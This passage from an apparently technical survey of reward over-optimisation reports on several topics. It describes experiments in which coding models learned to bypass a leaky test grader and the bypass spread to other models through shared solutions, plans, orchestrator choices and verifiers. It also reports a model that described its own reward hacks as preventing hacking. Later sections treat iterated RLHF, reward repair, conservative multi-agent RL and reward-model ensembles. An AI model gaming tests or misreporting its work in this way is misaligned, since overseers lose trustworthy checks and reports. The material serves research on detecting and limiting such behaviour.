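The researchers then used two of the trained models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B, as sources, and fourteen models that had received none of this training as targets. Before each problem, a target saw several of the source's solutions to other problems. In the instructions, the researchers described these solutions as teammates' work that had passed the automated grader. The table shows how often some of the targets submitted a confirmed bypass after seeing five examples.

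| Target | Qwen source | Gemma source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

A 14-billion-parameter model thus changed the behaviour of much stronger models that received no further training. A conservative training objective cannot act at this stage, though it might have helped earlier by keeping the source from learning the exploit or by making the targets less likely to copy it. Claude Opus 5 copied the exploit far less often than Claude Opus 4.7, so susceptibility varies, but the study cannot show which training differences were responsible. Copying also stayed below 1% in six of the eight open targets with the Qwen source, perhaps because some of them could not reproduce the bypass.

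A model that rarely bypasses tests on its first attempt can do so more often when revising. In another experiment, targets whose first attempt failed saw the test output and could revise their code for up to eight rounds. With ten examples from the Qwen source, GPT-5.5 bypassed the tests in 24.9% of these cases, compared with 0.4% on first attempts. The two figures cover different sets of problems, since only failures led to revision.

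The exploit also spread through plans written in ordinary language. When the Qwen source wrote plans for other models to implement, Llama-3.3-70B bypassed the tests on 16.0% of problems in a single attempt, and on 40.9% when both the planner and the coder could revise their work after a failure. With an untrained planner, no coder bypassed the tests on more than 1.0% of problems.

Sources trained only on the documents, or only with reinforcement learning, rarely spread the exploit, and the highest rate for any target was 2.1%. A Gemma model with neither kind of training spread it about as much as the trained Gemma source did when instructed to bypass the tests and encourage others to do so. Spread apparently depended on whether the shared code contained a working bypass, not on how the source had learned it.

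### When a bypass keeps spreading

An exploit could still disappear once its source is gone. To test this, the researchers built chains of six targets, all copies of the same model. The first target learned from the source's solutions, and each later target saw only the previous target's solutions that had passed the leaky evaluator.

Suppose that a small share $x$ of the solutions passed along are bypasses. An agent that sees $k$ of them has a chance of about $kx$ of seeing a bypass. If it then produces one with probability $\theta$, its overall rate of bypassing is about $kx\theta$. Let $u$ be the probability that it passes without any bypass among its examples. The share of bypasses among its own passing solutions is then roughly $kx\theta/u$, so each step multiplies the share by

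$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\theta}{u}$$

This is the propagation factor. With $k = 5$ and $\theta = 0.1$, it is 0.63 if $u = 0.8$ and 1.67 if $u = 0.3$. Over three steps, a share of 1% would shrink to about 0.2% in the first case and grow to about 4.6% in the second. Bypasses therefore spread more easily on hard tasks, even if agents are no more willing to cheat on them, because there are fewer genuine solutions to dilute the bypasses.

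The formula assumes that agents never bypass the tests without an example, and that $\theta$ and $u$ stay the same along the chain. It also holds only while bypasses are rare, so a factor below 1 does not rule out growth from a larger initial share.

On the full set of problems, genuine solutions generally diluted the bypasses. On hard problems, which the untrained model solved in at most half of its attempts, several chains kept bypassing the tests after the source had left. Bypassing grew most clearly with Gemini 3.1 Pro in chains that began with the Gemma source. Its estimated propagation factor on hard problems was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the copied code contained comments justifying the bypass, and below 1 when it did not.

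These justifications became more frequent and more persuasive along the chain. The sixth model was also a more effective source than the original Gemma source. After five examples from the sixth model, Qwen3-235B bypassed the tests in 66.9% of submissions, compared with 12.1% after five from Gemma. So $\theta$ was not really constant, and a developer who measured the spread only at the first step would have underestimated it.

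Hu and colleagues also tested whether extra genuine solutions could stop the growth. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, the formula predicted that growth would stop once the extra solutions made up 53% of the candidates for sharing. The bypasses persisted at 36% and declined at both 53% and 69%. They ran only three chains at each level, but the result supports the formula and suggests that adding solutions already approved by a reliable check could stop the growth.

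### Choosing agents and combining their work

A bypass can affect a group even if no other agent copies it. In one experiment, an orchestrator (a model that assigns tasks) chose among four coders based on their earlier code and their record of passing the leaky evaluator. Several orchestrators chose the source of the bypass more often than an untrained version of the same model. Some did so even when they had no information about the coders' size or cost. These orchestrators were selecting agents for a high proxy score, much as best-of-n sampling selects responses.

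In another experiment, a model combined the work of the source and three clean coders into a final solution. When the source had passed but no clean coder had, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a bypass in 23.1% of cases with the Qwen source and 42.7% with the Gemma source. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 34.5% and 12.8% of cases, respectively. When at least one clean coder had also passed, the rate was below 1% for every model. Bypasses were also most successful in the chains when genuine solutions were scarce.

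These experiments covered only Python problems and three known methods of bypassing the tests, in groups that researchers had put together.

### Reviewers that also reject good work

The researchers tested two kinds of review, using the Qwen source as the planner. In self-review, the coder had to check whether its program solved the problem and rewrite it if not. This reduced bypassing for every coder, but most still produced some.

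Rationalisation may be part of the reason. In a separate test, a small Qwen model was trained under instructions that described the bypasses as misaligned. It could still identify them as reward hacks, but when asked about its own use of them, it often described them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

Separate verifier models worked better and blocked most bypasses. When the coder could revise its work after a rejection, several verifiers reduced delivered bypasses to zero or nearly zero, but even these verifiers rejected some genuine solutions. Most verifiers were also more likely to accept a bypass when told that the program had passed the leaky evaluator.

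Rejecting genuine solutions wastes work, and it also removes the solutions that dilute bypasses. If a verifier accepts a fraction $a_H$ of bypasses and a fraction $a_N$ of other passing solutions, the propagation factor becomes

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{gate}} = \mathcal{R}\,\frac{a_H}{a_N}$$

Take the earlier example in which the factor was 1.67. The table compares two invented verifiers.

| Verifier | Bypasses accepted | Other passing solutions accepted | New factor |
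|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40% | 95% | 0.70 |
| Severe | 10% | 15% | 1.11 |

The severe verifier lets through far fewer bypasses, but their share still grows from one agent to the next. The lenient verifier stops this growth but would be a poor final check, because it releases 40% of the bypasses it checks. A developer may therefore want a lenient verifier for what agents share with each other and a stricter one for what reaches users.

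### Collecting new comparisons after each round

Developers can try to correct a learned reward model by collecting new comparisons of the behaviour it has scored wrongly. In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a policy, ask annotators to compare its new responses, retrain the reward model on those choices and then train the policy again. This addresses extrapolation directly, because the new comparisons cover the kinds of responses that the policy produces after optimisation.

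Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a language model of 410 million parameters. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger gold reward model replaced human annotators. It had 7 billion parameters, while most of the proxy models had 70 million. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions.

In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. When each round restarted from the initial policy, the gold reward in the fourth round stayed positive at those distances. Most methods gained little after the third round, and all still showed some over-optimisation.

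The best results came from training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds together. By the end it had four times as much data, which would have helped wherever the data came from. But a reward model trained only on the latest round also prevented the collapse, with no more data than the first reward model had. The source of the comparisons therefore matters as well as their number. The study did not include a run that collected all the comparisons from the initial policy, which would have shown how much the amount of data contributes by itself.

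Repairing the reward model did not necessarily repair the policy. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. When the policy started afresh each round, with comparisons selected in the same way, results improved from round to round. Prolonged training had made the policy's behaviour less varied, and it could not recover. A developer who finds a fault in a deployed agent's reward may therefore need to return to an earlier version of the agent in addition to correcting the reward.

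Wolf and colleagues also tried a pessimistic rule that gave each response the lowest score assigned by any round's reward model. By the fourth round, with reward models of 160 million parameters, this rule nearly matched the results of pooling all the comparisons. Developers can therefore use new feedback and pessimism together.

### Correcting a reward written by hand

Another option is to keep a proxy that a person has written and learn only a correction to it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call their method Preference-Based Reward Repair. It uses the reward

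$$\hat r = r_{\text{proxy}} + g$$

where $g$ is a correction that starts at zero. The method repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record how this policy behaves, and how a reference policy behaves in the same environment. The reference might be an older policy or one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
3. Collect preferences between the two sets of recordings.
4. Adjust $g$ to fit the preferences.

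Two extra terms in the loss limit the correction. One keeps $g$ near zero on pairs of recordings that the original proxy ranked correctly. The other keeps $g$ near zero on the recording that people preferred in each pair that the proxy ranked wrongly.

The earlier highway example shows what the second of these terms does. The average-speed proxy gave a score of 19 when a car stayed blocked on the ramp and 18 when it merged. Suppose 82% of people prefer the merge. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the merge should then score 1.5 more than the blockage, so the gap between the scores has to change by 2.5. Raising the merge's score by 2.5 would add a penalty proportional to 2.5², or 6.25. Lowering the blockage's score by the same amount would add no penalty, so the method lowers that score. This is mildly pessimistic, because when either score could be wrong, the method treats the worse behaviour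 as overrated. Both terms lose weight over time, so the method can later raise scores that were too low.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on versions of the traffic, epidemic policy and glucose control tasks that Pan and colleagues had used, and on a small grid world where an agent waters tomatoes. They simulated the preferences using the true reward. After two updates, the method beat every alternative on three tasks and tied with the best on the traffic task. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks and outperformed its reference policy. Each result is an average over only three runs.

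One alternative was a conservative method that optimised the original proxy but penalised departures from the reference policy. The repaired reward gave better results. The comparison somewhat favours repair because the researchers deliberately studied cases without a good reference policy, and a penalty that keeps an agent close to a poor policy limits what it can achieve. A poor reference can still be useful for comparison, however. The repair method still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was randomly initialised.

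When the researchers trained policies for longer on the repaired rewards, performance held up or improved on the traffic and epidemic tasks but eventually declined on the glucose task. They also prove that the repaired reward will eventually produce a policy at least as good as the reference, but the proof assumes unlimited data and noise-free preferences, so it does not guarantee this result after a limited number of comparisons.

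### Repair when several agents learn

Each study trained only one learner. Wolf and colleagues used one language model, and in the traffic task a single controller steered all the autonomous vehicles. Repeated feedback may work less well when several agents change at once.

The two robots at the narrow passage show how it could fail. Both learned to go because a reward model had scored each robot's move separately, using data in which the other usually waited. Suppose each robot chooses the higher-scoring move 90% of the time after each round of training, and the developer retrains the reward model only on the latest meetings.

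| Robots' usual move | New score for going | New score for waiting | Average total true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2.3 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Go | −3.3 | 0.9 | −5.76 |

When both robots usually wait, the new scores favour going, and when both usually go, they favour waiting. The robots therefore alternate between waiting and going indefinitely, even though each reward model is accurate for the meetings it was trained on. Pooling the data from all rounds slows the alternation but does not stop it. After the first round of collisions, the robots would wait for 13 rounds before the pooled scores favoured going again.

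If the reward model scored the joint action instead, it would soon learn from the same meetings that it is best for one robot to go and the other to wait, worth 4 in total. This works if one developer trains both robots and can assign them different moves. New feedback is therefore not enough, because the reward model must also be able to represent how the agents' actions interact.

A comparison of two long recordings can show which run went better without showing which action made the difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this problem probably caused some of the noise in their results. With ten agents acting at every step, there would be many more actions that could explain the difference.

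### Checks are proxies too

One objection is that these remedies only replace one proxy with another. A verifier's verdict or a new reward model's score also stands in for what people want, so agents could learn to exploit it. There is evidence for this. Some of the Qwen models' programs passed even the strict evaluator without solving the problem, mostly because they contained the answers to the test cases. Over-optimisation also persisted through four rounds of new comparisons, and the repaired glucose reward failed under longer training.

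The objection is weaker for a check that agents do not train on, because they are under no pressure to find its flaws. That pressure returns once they can revise their work in response to the check's verdicts. If a check wrongly accepts 5% of bypasses and its errors are independent, an agent that submits four bypasses has a 19% chance of getting at least one accepted. Developers can reduce this risk by limiting attempts and keeping a second check that agents never see.

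A second check is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two checks each miss 10% of bypasses independently, together they miss 1%, but if both miss the same ones, the second adds nothing. Telling the verifiers that a program had passed the leaky evaluator probably made their mistakes more like the evaluator's, which would explain why most of them accepted more bypasses. For the same reason, Hu and colleagues recommend a final evaluator that doesn't share the weaknesses of the one used in training.

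Finding out that a proxy has failed is also easier than catching every failure. If 3% of submissions bypass the tests, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one bypass. If an inspector spots it, the developer can fix the evaluator for all submissions. But the inspector has to recognise a bad result, which is fairly easy for a program that should solve a stated problem and harder for the joint behaviour of many agents. An adversary could also corrupt what the inspector sees, as in the spoofing that Manheim describes.

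When a reward is learned from human preferences, more feedback from the same annotators cannot correct their shared errors. If they overrate flattery, as in the earlier example, their new comparisons will repeat the error, and so will a verifier trained on their judgements. Correcting it would require people who judge differently, for instance because they have time to check whether the answer is true.

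## Whether caution costs more as agents are added

A penalty that keeps agents from exploiting a faulty score also prevents some behaviour that would be better than anything in the data. Some researchers argue that this drawback grows so quickly with the number of agents that a large group under a strong penalty can hardly learn.

Nearly all the evidence comes from offline learning in simulated games and robot control, where the dataset records the true reward at every step. These experiments therefore test errors in estimating value, not errors in a preference model.

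### How value estimates run away

An action's Q-value is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less. A common method of learning Q-values moves the estimate for each recorded action towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the recorded reward, $s'$ is the state that followed, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. The first term is correct. The second is the learner's own estimate for the best next action, which may be one that the data never tried. Estimates for untried actions can be too high or too low, and taking the maximum favours those that are too high. The error then enters the estimate for the previous action, and so on backwards. An agent that could try the overrated action would soon be disappointed and correct its estimate, but an offline learner can't.

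Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the learner always rates some untried action 20% above the recorded one. Each round of updates then multiplies the estimate by about 1.19 and adds the reward, so the estimate at least doubles about every four rounds. Any gap above about 1% would make the estimate grow without limit.

With more agents, a larger share of joint actions is missing from the data. *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shao, Qu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the danger with a toy problem in which five agents must move to one of three states and stay there. The dataset held 1,000 samples, all with rewards above 80% of the maximum. The researchers trained the agents with QMIX, which feeds each agent's Q-value into a network that outputs one value for the team. Without a penalty, the value estimates grew exponentially and the agents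 performed poorly.

The number of agents may not be the whole explanation. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and Zhang, 2026) found that a mixing network of this kind can make estimates explode even on expert data. Separate estimates for each agent, or a plain sum of them, stayed stable on the same data. *B3C* (Kim and Sycara, 2026) gives better evidence on the effect of the number of agents, because it kept the design fixed while training 3, 6 and 9 agents to chase prey. Without a limit, the estimates diverged faster as the group grew.

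### A penalty that multiplies

Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced for single agents in 2020, counters overestimation with an extra term. With $\pi$ for the policy in training and $\beta$ for the behaviour policy that produced the data, the learner minimises

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}[Q(s,a)]\right) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[(Q(s,a) - \text{target})^2\right]$$

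The first part lowers the values of actions that the new policy favours and raises those of recorded actions, with a strength set by $\alpha$. The second part fits the Q-values to their targets. If the learner can store a separate value for each action, each value falls below its target by $\alpha(\pi(a)/\beta(a) - 1)$.

Suppose a robot waited two thirds of the time in the data and went one third of the time, and the new policy reverses these shares. The value of going falls by $\alpha$, and the value of waiting rises by $\alpha/2$. Averaged over what the new policy does, the penalty is

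$$\alpha\left(\sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{\beta(a)} - 1\right)$$

The sum here is 1.5, so the average penalty is $0.5\alpha$. A policy that copied the data exactly would pay nothing.

Too much caution can be a problem even for one agent. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) proposes learning from several recorded steps at a time, partly to correct estimates that are too pessimistic. The question for groups is whether this problem gets worse as agents are added.

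The simplest extension treats the group as a single agent whose action is the joint action. If the agents act independently, their sums multiply, so the penalty for $n$ agents with a sum of 1.5 each is $1.5^n - 1$, in units of $\alpha$. In counterfactual conservative Q-learning (CFCQL), Shao and colleagues instead penalise one agent's departure at a time, with the other agents' actions taken from the data, and average the penalties.

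| Agents | Joint penalty | CFCQL penalty | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 0.5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 56.7 | 0.5 | 2.31 |

The last column matters for preference learning, where the usual penalty is the KL divergence, which adds up across agents instead of multiplying. The exponential growth comes from the joint form of conservative Q-learning and does not necessarily occur with other conservative objectives.

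A developer could reduce $\alpha$ as the group grows, but no single value suits every case. Reducing the joint penalty for ten agents from 56.7 to 0.5 means dividing $\alpha$ by 113. If only one of the ten then changed its behaviour, the penalty would be less than 0.005. CFCQL has a milder version of the same problem. With equal weights, the penalty for a lone deviator among ten is 0.05, a tenth of what it would be if that agent were alone. Shao and colleagues therefore propose giving more weight to the agents that deviate most. However, the formula in their appendix for games with discrete actions has the opposite sign and would give those agents less weight.

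### What the milder penalty leaves out

Shao and colleagues prove that CFCQL still underestimates the value of a policy if $\alpha$ is large enough. They also bound how far each method can fall short of the best policy. If every agent's behaviour policy gives each action a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, the bounds, apart from sampling error, are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^n} - 1\right) \text{ for the joint penalty} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1\right) \text{ for CFCQL}$$

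With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and five agents, the brackets are 99,999 and 9. These are upper bounds on the loss, and the actual loss may be far smaller. The comparison also gives both methods the same $\alpha$, which favours CFCQL.

Like unilateral coverage, the CFCQL penalty considers only one agent's deviation at a time. If two agents both switch to actions that the data lack, the penalty never samples that combination, so the combination's estimated value depends on how the network generalises. For tasks with continuous actions, Shao and colleagues therefore also improve each agent's policy against the others' recorded actions. Optimising the values of joint deviations was evidently not safe. When they evaluated the agents' new actions together instead, the score on expert data for a simulated running robot fell from 118.5 to 3.7, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

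Training against recorded partners can also bring back the failure at the narrow passage, where each of the two robots learned to go because the other had usually waited. A strong enough penalty would prevent this failure, which can occur even when the reward estimates are accurate for every joint action.

### Results by group size and task

Shao and colleagues ran the most direct test of group size, in which agents learned to spread out evenly along a line from 1,000 recordings of an expert policy. As agents were added, joint conservative Q-learning's performance relative to the expert fell sharply, while CFCQL's stayed about the same. The test used only expert data, the setting where a penalty on unusual actions is strictest and agents have the least to gain from departing from the data.

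They also tested both methods on battles in the video game StarCraft II. The next table shows each method's win rate on each map, averaged over four datasets, and includes a policy that only imitates the data.

| Map | Agents | Rated difficulty | Joint penalty | CFCQL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 | Easy | 29.8% | 49.8% | 32.0% |
| 2s3z | 5 | Easy | 38.5% | 69.5% | 47.5% |
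| 5m_vs_6m | 5 | Hard | 4.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 | Super hard | 2.5% | 45.3% | 34.5% |

CFCQL is well ahead on every map, but group size alone cannot explain the pattern. Results under the joint penalty differ greatly between the two five-agent maps, and they were better on an easy map with five agents than on another map with three.

Excessive caution does not fully explain the failures either. Copying the data makes the penalty zero, so in theory a penalty that is too strong should push a policy towards imitation. On expert data for the two harder maps, imitation won 82% and 60% of battles, while the joint method won 1% and 0%. Something else probably went wrong in training, possibly the estimate of the penalty, which used a sample of joint actions because there were too many to evaluate them all.

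### When the penalty is not joint

In *Plan Better Amid Conservatism*, Pan, Huang and colleagues (2021; a different team from the Pan and colleagues who studied traffic control) trained agents to cover a set of landmarks without colliding or choosing the same one. The improvement over the behaviour policy shrank sharply as the group grew from one agent to five. The multiplying penalty cannot explain this decline, because each agent applied conservative Q-learning to its own observations and actions, so its penalty did not depend on how many others there were.

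In a control experiment where each agent had its own landmark and was rewarded only for reaching it, the decline disappeared. The decline in the first task therefore came from the need to coordinate. When a task needs every agent, one agent that learns its part badly can spoil the result.

The researchers trace the individual failures to poor local optima. An agent usually improves its policy by moving its action in the direction that increases the estimated value. If the estimates have a peak of 5 on the left and a peak of 9 on the right, an agent that starts on the left slope will stop at 5. Training the policy faster or with more updates did not solve the problem. Across learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.1, the highest return was 268, at a rate of 0.01, and making five updates per step instead of one raised this only to 279.

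Their remedy, OMAR, keeps the penalty and searches more widely for good actions:

1. Draw a set of candidate actions at random.
2. Estimate the value of each one and move the sampling towards those with high values.
3. After several rounds, pick the best candidate and pull the policy towards it, while continuing the usual uphill steps.

On three tasks in which simulated particles cooperate, OMAR beat independent conservative Q-learning on all twelve datasets and used about 5% more computing time. On expert data for the running robot, it raised the score from 64.2 to 113.5. In StarCraft, it improved the average result by 76.7%.

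The evidence that local optima cause the problem is weaker than the evidence for the coordination finding. It consists of one agent's estimated values at one moment and the success of the remedy, OMAR. But OMAR also helped single agents navigate mazes, so its benefit is not limited to groups. Each agent's value estimates left out the other agents' actions, which might have caused some of the miscoordination. The comparison by group size did not include a learner without a penalty, so it does not show that conservatism caused the decline.

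With a learned reward model, OMAR would also make agents better at finding actions that the model overrates. The method would help only if the estimates were cautious enough to keep the wider search from favouring those actions.

### Weak baselines and later comparisons

The view that caution must be applied agent by agent has spread into applied work. The 2026 paper *XAI-Guided Conservative Decentralized Execution for Offline Multi-Agent Network Slicing*, on dividing the capacity of communication networks, presents CFCQL as a way to prevent the excessive pessimism of direct extensions. But later tests have made the advantage of the more elaborate methods less certain.

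Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues (2024), in *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL*, examined five well-known papers, including those on OMAR and CFCQL. All five used a baseline called "multi-agent CQL", but the name referred to markedly different algorithms. Which of two reasonable versions performed better depended on the StarCraft map. Most of the papers used only five random seeds (repeated runs from different starting points), and some lacked public code for their baselines.

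The team then ran simple methods on the original datasets, and these matched or beat the best published result on 35 of 47. A match may just mean that the results were too noisy to show a significant difference, but the finding makes it hard to treat a poor baseline score as a limit on what conservative learning can do.

One of the simple methods trained each agent separately with conservative Q-learning. On a StarCraft map with eight agents and medium-quality data, its return was 19.1, compared with 10.7 for imitation. With poor data, the returns were about the same, at 4.9 for conservative Q-learning and 5.4 for imitation. Eight cautious agents can therefore still do much better than the behaviour in their data.

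OMAR's success in StarCraft has also proved hard to reproduce. The released code handles only continuous actions, so Shao and colleagues wrote their own version for the game. Their version won no battles on three of the four datasets for 3s_vs_5z and at most 4% on any dataset for 6h_vs_8z. This is not a clean replication, because the original tests used different datasets and mostly different maps.

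Kim and Sycara's method, B3C, limits value estimates more simply, by capping the estimated future value in the target at the highest total reward of any recorded episode. If that total is 50 and the learner estimates a future value of 80, the target uses 50. B3C also penalises the policy for departing from recorded actions, and the cap allows this penalty to be weakened without the estimates diverging.

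The next table averages the published scores on the twelve particle datasets, which involve three or four learning agents. Kim and Sycara print OMAR's score on one dataset as 6.9, apparently by mistake, so OMAR's average uses its original score of 34.4.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning, joint penalty | 41 |
| Conservative Q-learning, separate agents | 44 |
| Imitation penalty, as first reported | 48 |
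| OMAR | 59 |
| CFCQL | 82 |
| Imitation penalty, retuned | 90 |
| B3C | 94 |

Retuning an old baseline raised its average score by 42 points, and adding the cap raised it by another 4. On random data for the task of chasing prey, tuning alone raised the baseline's score from 5.7 to 105.0. The earlier version had stayed too close to bad data. Much of the performance loss that seemed to come from caution in these tasks therefore came from a badly chosen penalty strength. However, Kim and Sycara tuned their settings for each task, presumably by running the policies in the simulator, and a real offline learner might not have a simulator.

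The cap improved reliability more than average scores, and the worst of five runs was usually better with it. It did not prevent every failure, though. In one running-robot task with mixed data, B3C earned a return of 1,103, less than half the dataset's average, despite the paper's claim that B3C never collapsed. A lower cap improved that result.

In the broadest recent comparison, Lee and colleagues carried out 16,384 training runs on four continuous control tasks. The method of learning values made little difference, while the methods of combining the agents' values and turning them into a policy mattered much more. Policies trained to maximise the value estimates often did badly, even with a penalty for departing from the data, because small departures by individual agents produced unfamiliar joint actions. Policies that imitated recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones, were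 more stable. Imitation is itself conservative, so the result favours one form of caution over another. Lee and colleagues did not test methods with explicit pessimism penalties, such as conservative Q-learning and CFCQL.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The arithmetic shows that a joint penalty of this form, at a fixed strength, becomes too severe as agents are added. The experiments show that other forms of caution can work with as many as eight or nine agents, and that a need for close coordination can make learning harder even when the penalty does not grow. They do not show how much of that difficulty comes from caution, or what happens when the reward itself is a learned estimate.

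A suitable experiment would train groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 agents on four versions of one task. In two versions the agents would have to coordinate, and in the other two each would work separately. Within each pair, one version would supply the true rewards and the other a reward model fitted to comparisons of the same recordings. Every version would need a hidden true reward for scoring, an imitation baseline and a learner without a penalty. The researchers would also have to run the experiment twice, once with the same total amount of data for every group size and once with the same amount per agent, since larger groups may otherwise fail only because they have less data per agent.

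For each group size, researchers would look for the weakest penalty that stops the true reward from falling during training, then measure how much of the possible improvement over the behaviour policy remains. Suppose 80% remained with two agents and 20% with sixteen. If the percentage fell just as much when the agents worked separately, the penalty would be scaling badly. If it fell only when they had to coordinate, interaction would be responsible, and if it fell only with the learned reward, the extra loss would come from guarding against the reward model's errors. Repeating the experiment with a joint penalty, a one-agent-at-a-time penalty and a KL penalty would show whether the answer depends on the penalty used.

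## Whether a proxy's errors show up as disagreement or distance from the data

A conservative objective can only penalise errors that it detects, however strong the penalty. The true reward is unavailable during training, so developers rely on two indirect signs of error, though some errors produce neither. One sign is disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. The other is the distance between the new policy's behaviour and a reference policy's.

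### Three ways to combine an ensemble

Suppose three reward models score three answers to the same question. Answer C is bad, but all three models overrate it.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 3, 9 | 7.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| B | 6, 6, 5 | 5.7 | 5 | 5.6 |
| C | 8, 8, 8 | 8.0 | 8 | 8.0 |

Between A and B, the mean picks A and the two cautious rules pick B. The lowest score can't be too high as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer, but the mean can be, because two high scores can outweigh a low one. Once C is available, though, all three rules pick it, since the models agree about it.

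*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives the three rules from a single formula. For an ensemble of $k$ models with scores $r_i$, it becomes

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the price of KL divergence in the training objective. When $\beta$ is very large, the formula gives the mean, and when it is close to zero, it gives the lowest score. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, A scores 4.1 and B scores 5.5, so a developer who weakens the KL penalty should take disagreement more seriously. C scores 8 whatever the value of $\beta$.

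The cautious rules also require all the models to share the same zero point, which training on comparisons does not determine. If the second model's scores were all 10 higher, A would score 9, 13 and 9, B would score 6, 16 and 5, and both cautious rules would choose A instead of B. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) prevent this by adding a loss term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

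### Ensembles against a gold model

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) report the first study of whether ensembles reduce over-optimisation in language models. They adapted Gao and colleagues' gold-model design, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In a second version of the dataset, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

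Each ensemble had five reward models, which started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data. They differed only in the initial values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data. Ensembles of four models did about as well as ensembles of five, but ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones (the abstract gives a maximum of 70%), compared with single models. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but averaging the models' rewards led to some when the labels were noisy.

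Percentage gains in reward depend on where zero falls on the scale, so win rates are easier to interpret. The next table shows how often the gold model scored the ensemble's response higher than a single model's when the labels were noisy.

| Method | Proxy size | Mean | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
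| Reinforcement learning | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n sampling, most of the benefit came from simply using several models, while in reinforcement learning more than half came from penalising disagreement between them.

Even so, the cautious rules eliminated over-optimisation in reinforcement learning only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01, which did not notably reduce performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which considerably reduced the gold reward.

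Coste and his co-authors also measured how much the reward models disagreed. With noisy labels, training the policy on the models' mean reward multiplied the variance between them by about 2.5, while adding a penalty on variance limited the increase to about 20%. Without the penalty, the policy was moving towards responses that only some of the models overrated. This is good evidence that the penalty works as intended.

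### Ensembles trained on human preferences

Eisenstein and his co-authors asked whether the models in an ensemble differ enough. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every size and task.

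The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles faithfully. The first two used human preference data, and the third used a model that judges whether a source supports a statement. The researchers compared ensembles of five separately pretrained models with ensembles of five that shared pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning.

All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but they disagreed when used to select responses. Given 16 summaries of a Reddit post, two of the largest models picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 40% of the time if they did not.

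Ensembles did better with separate pretraining than with shared pretraining. When choosing from 64 candidate summaries, a single model picked one that a larger reward model scored above the initial policy's summary in 85.3% of cases, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90.0% for one with separate pretraining. The differences were greater in reinforcement learning. The next table shows the larger model's average reward on the assistant task for policies trained against the smallest reward models. Both ensembles used the mean of their members' rewards.

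| KL penalty | Single model | Shared pretraining | Separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

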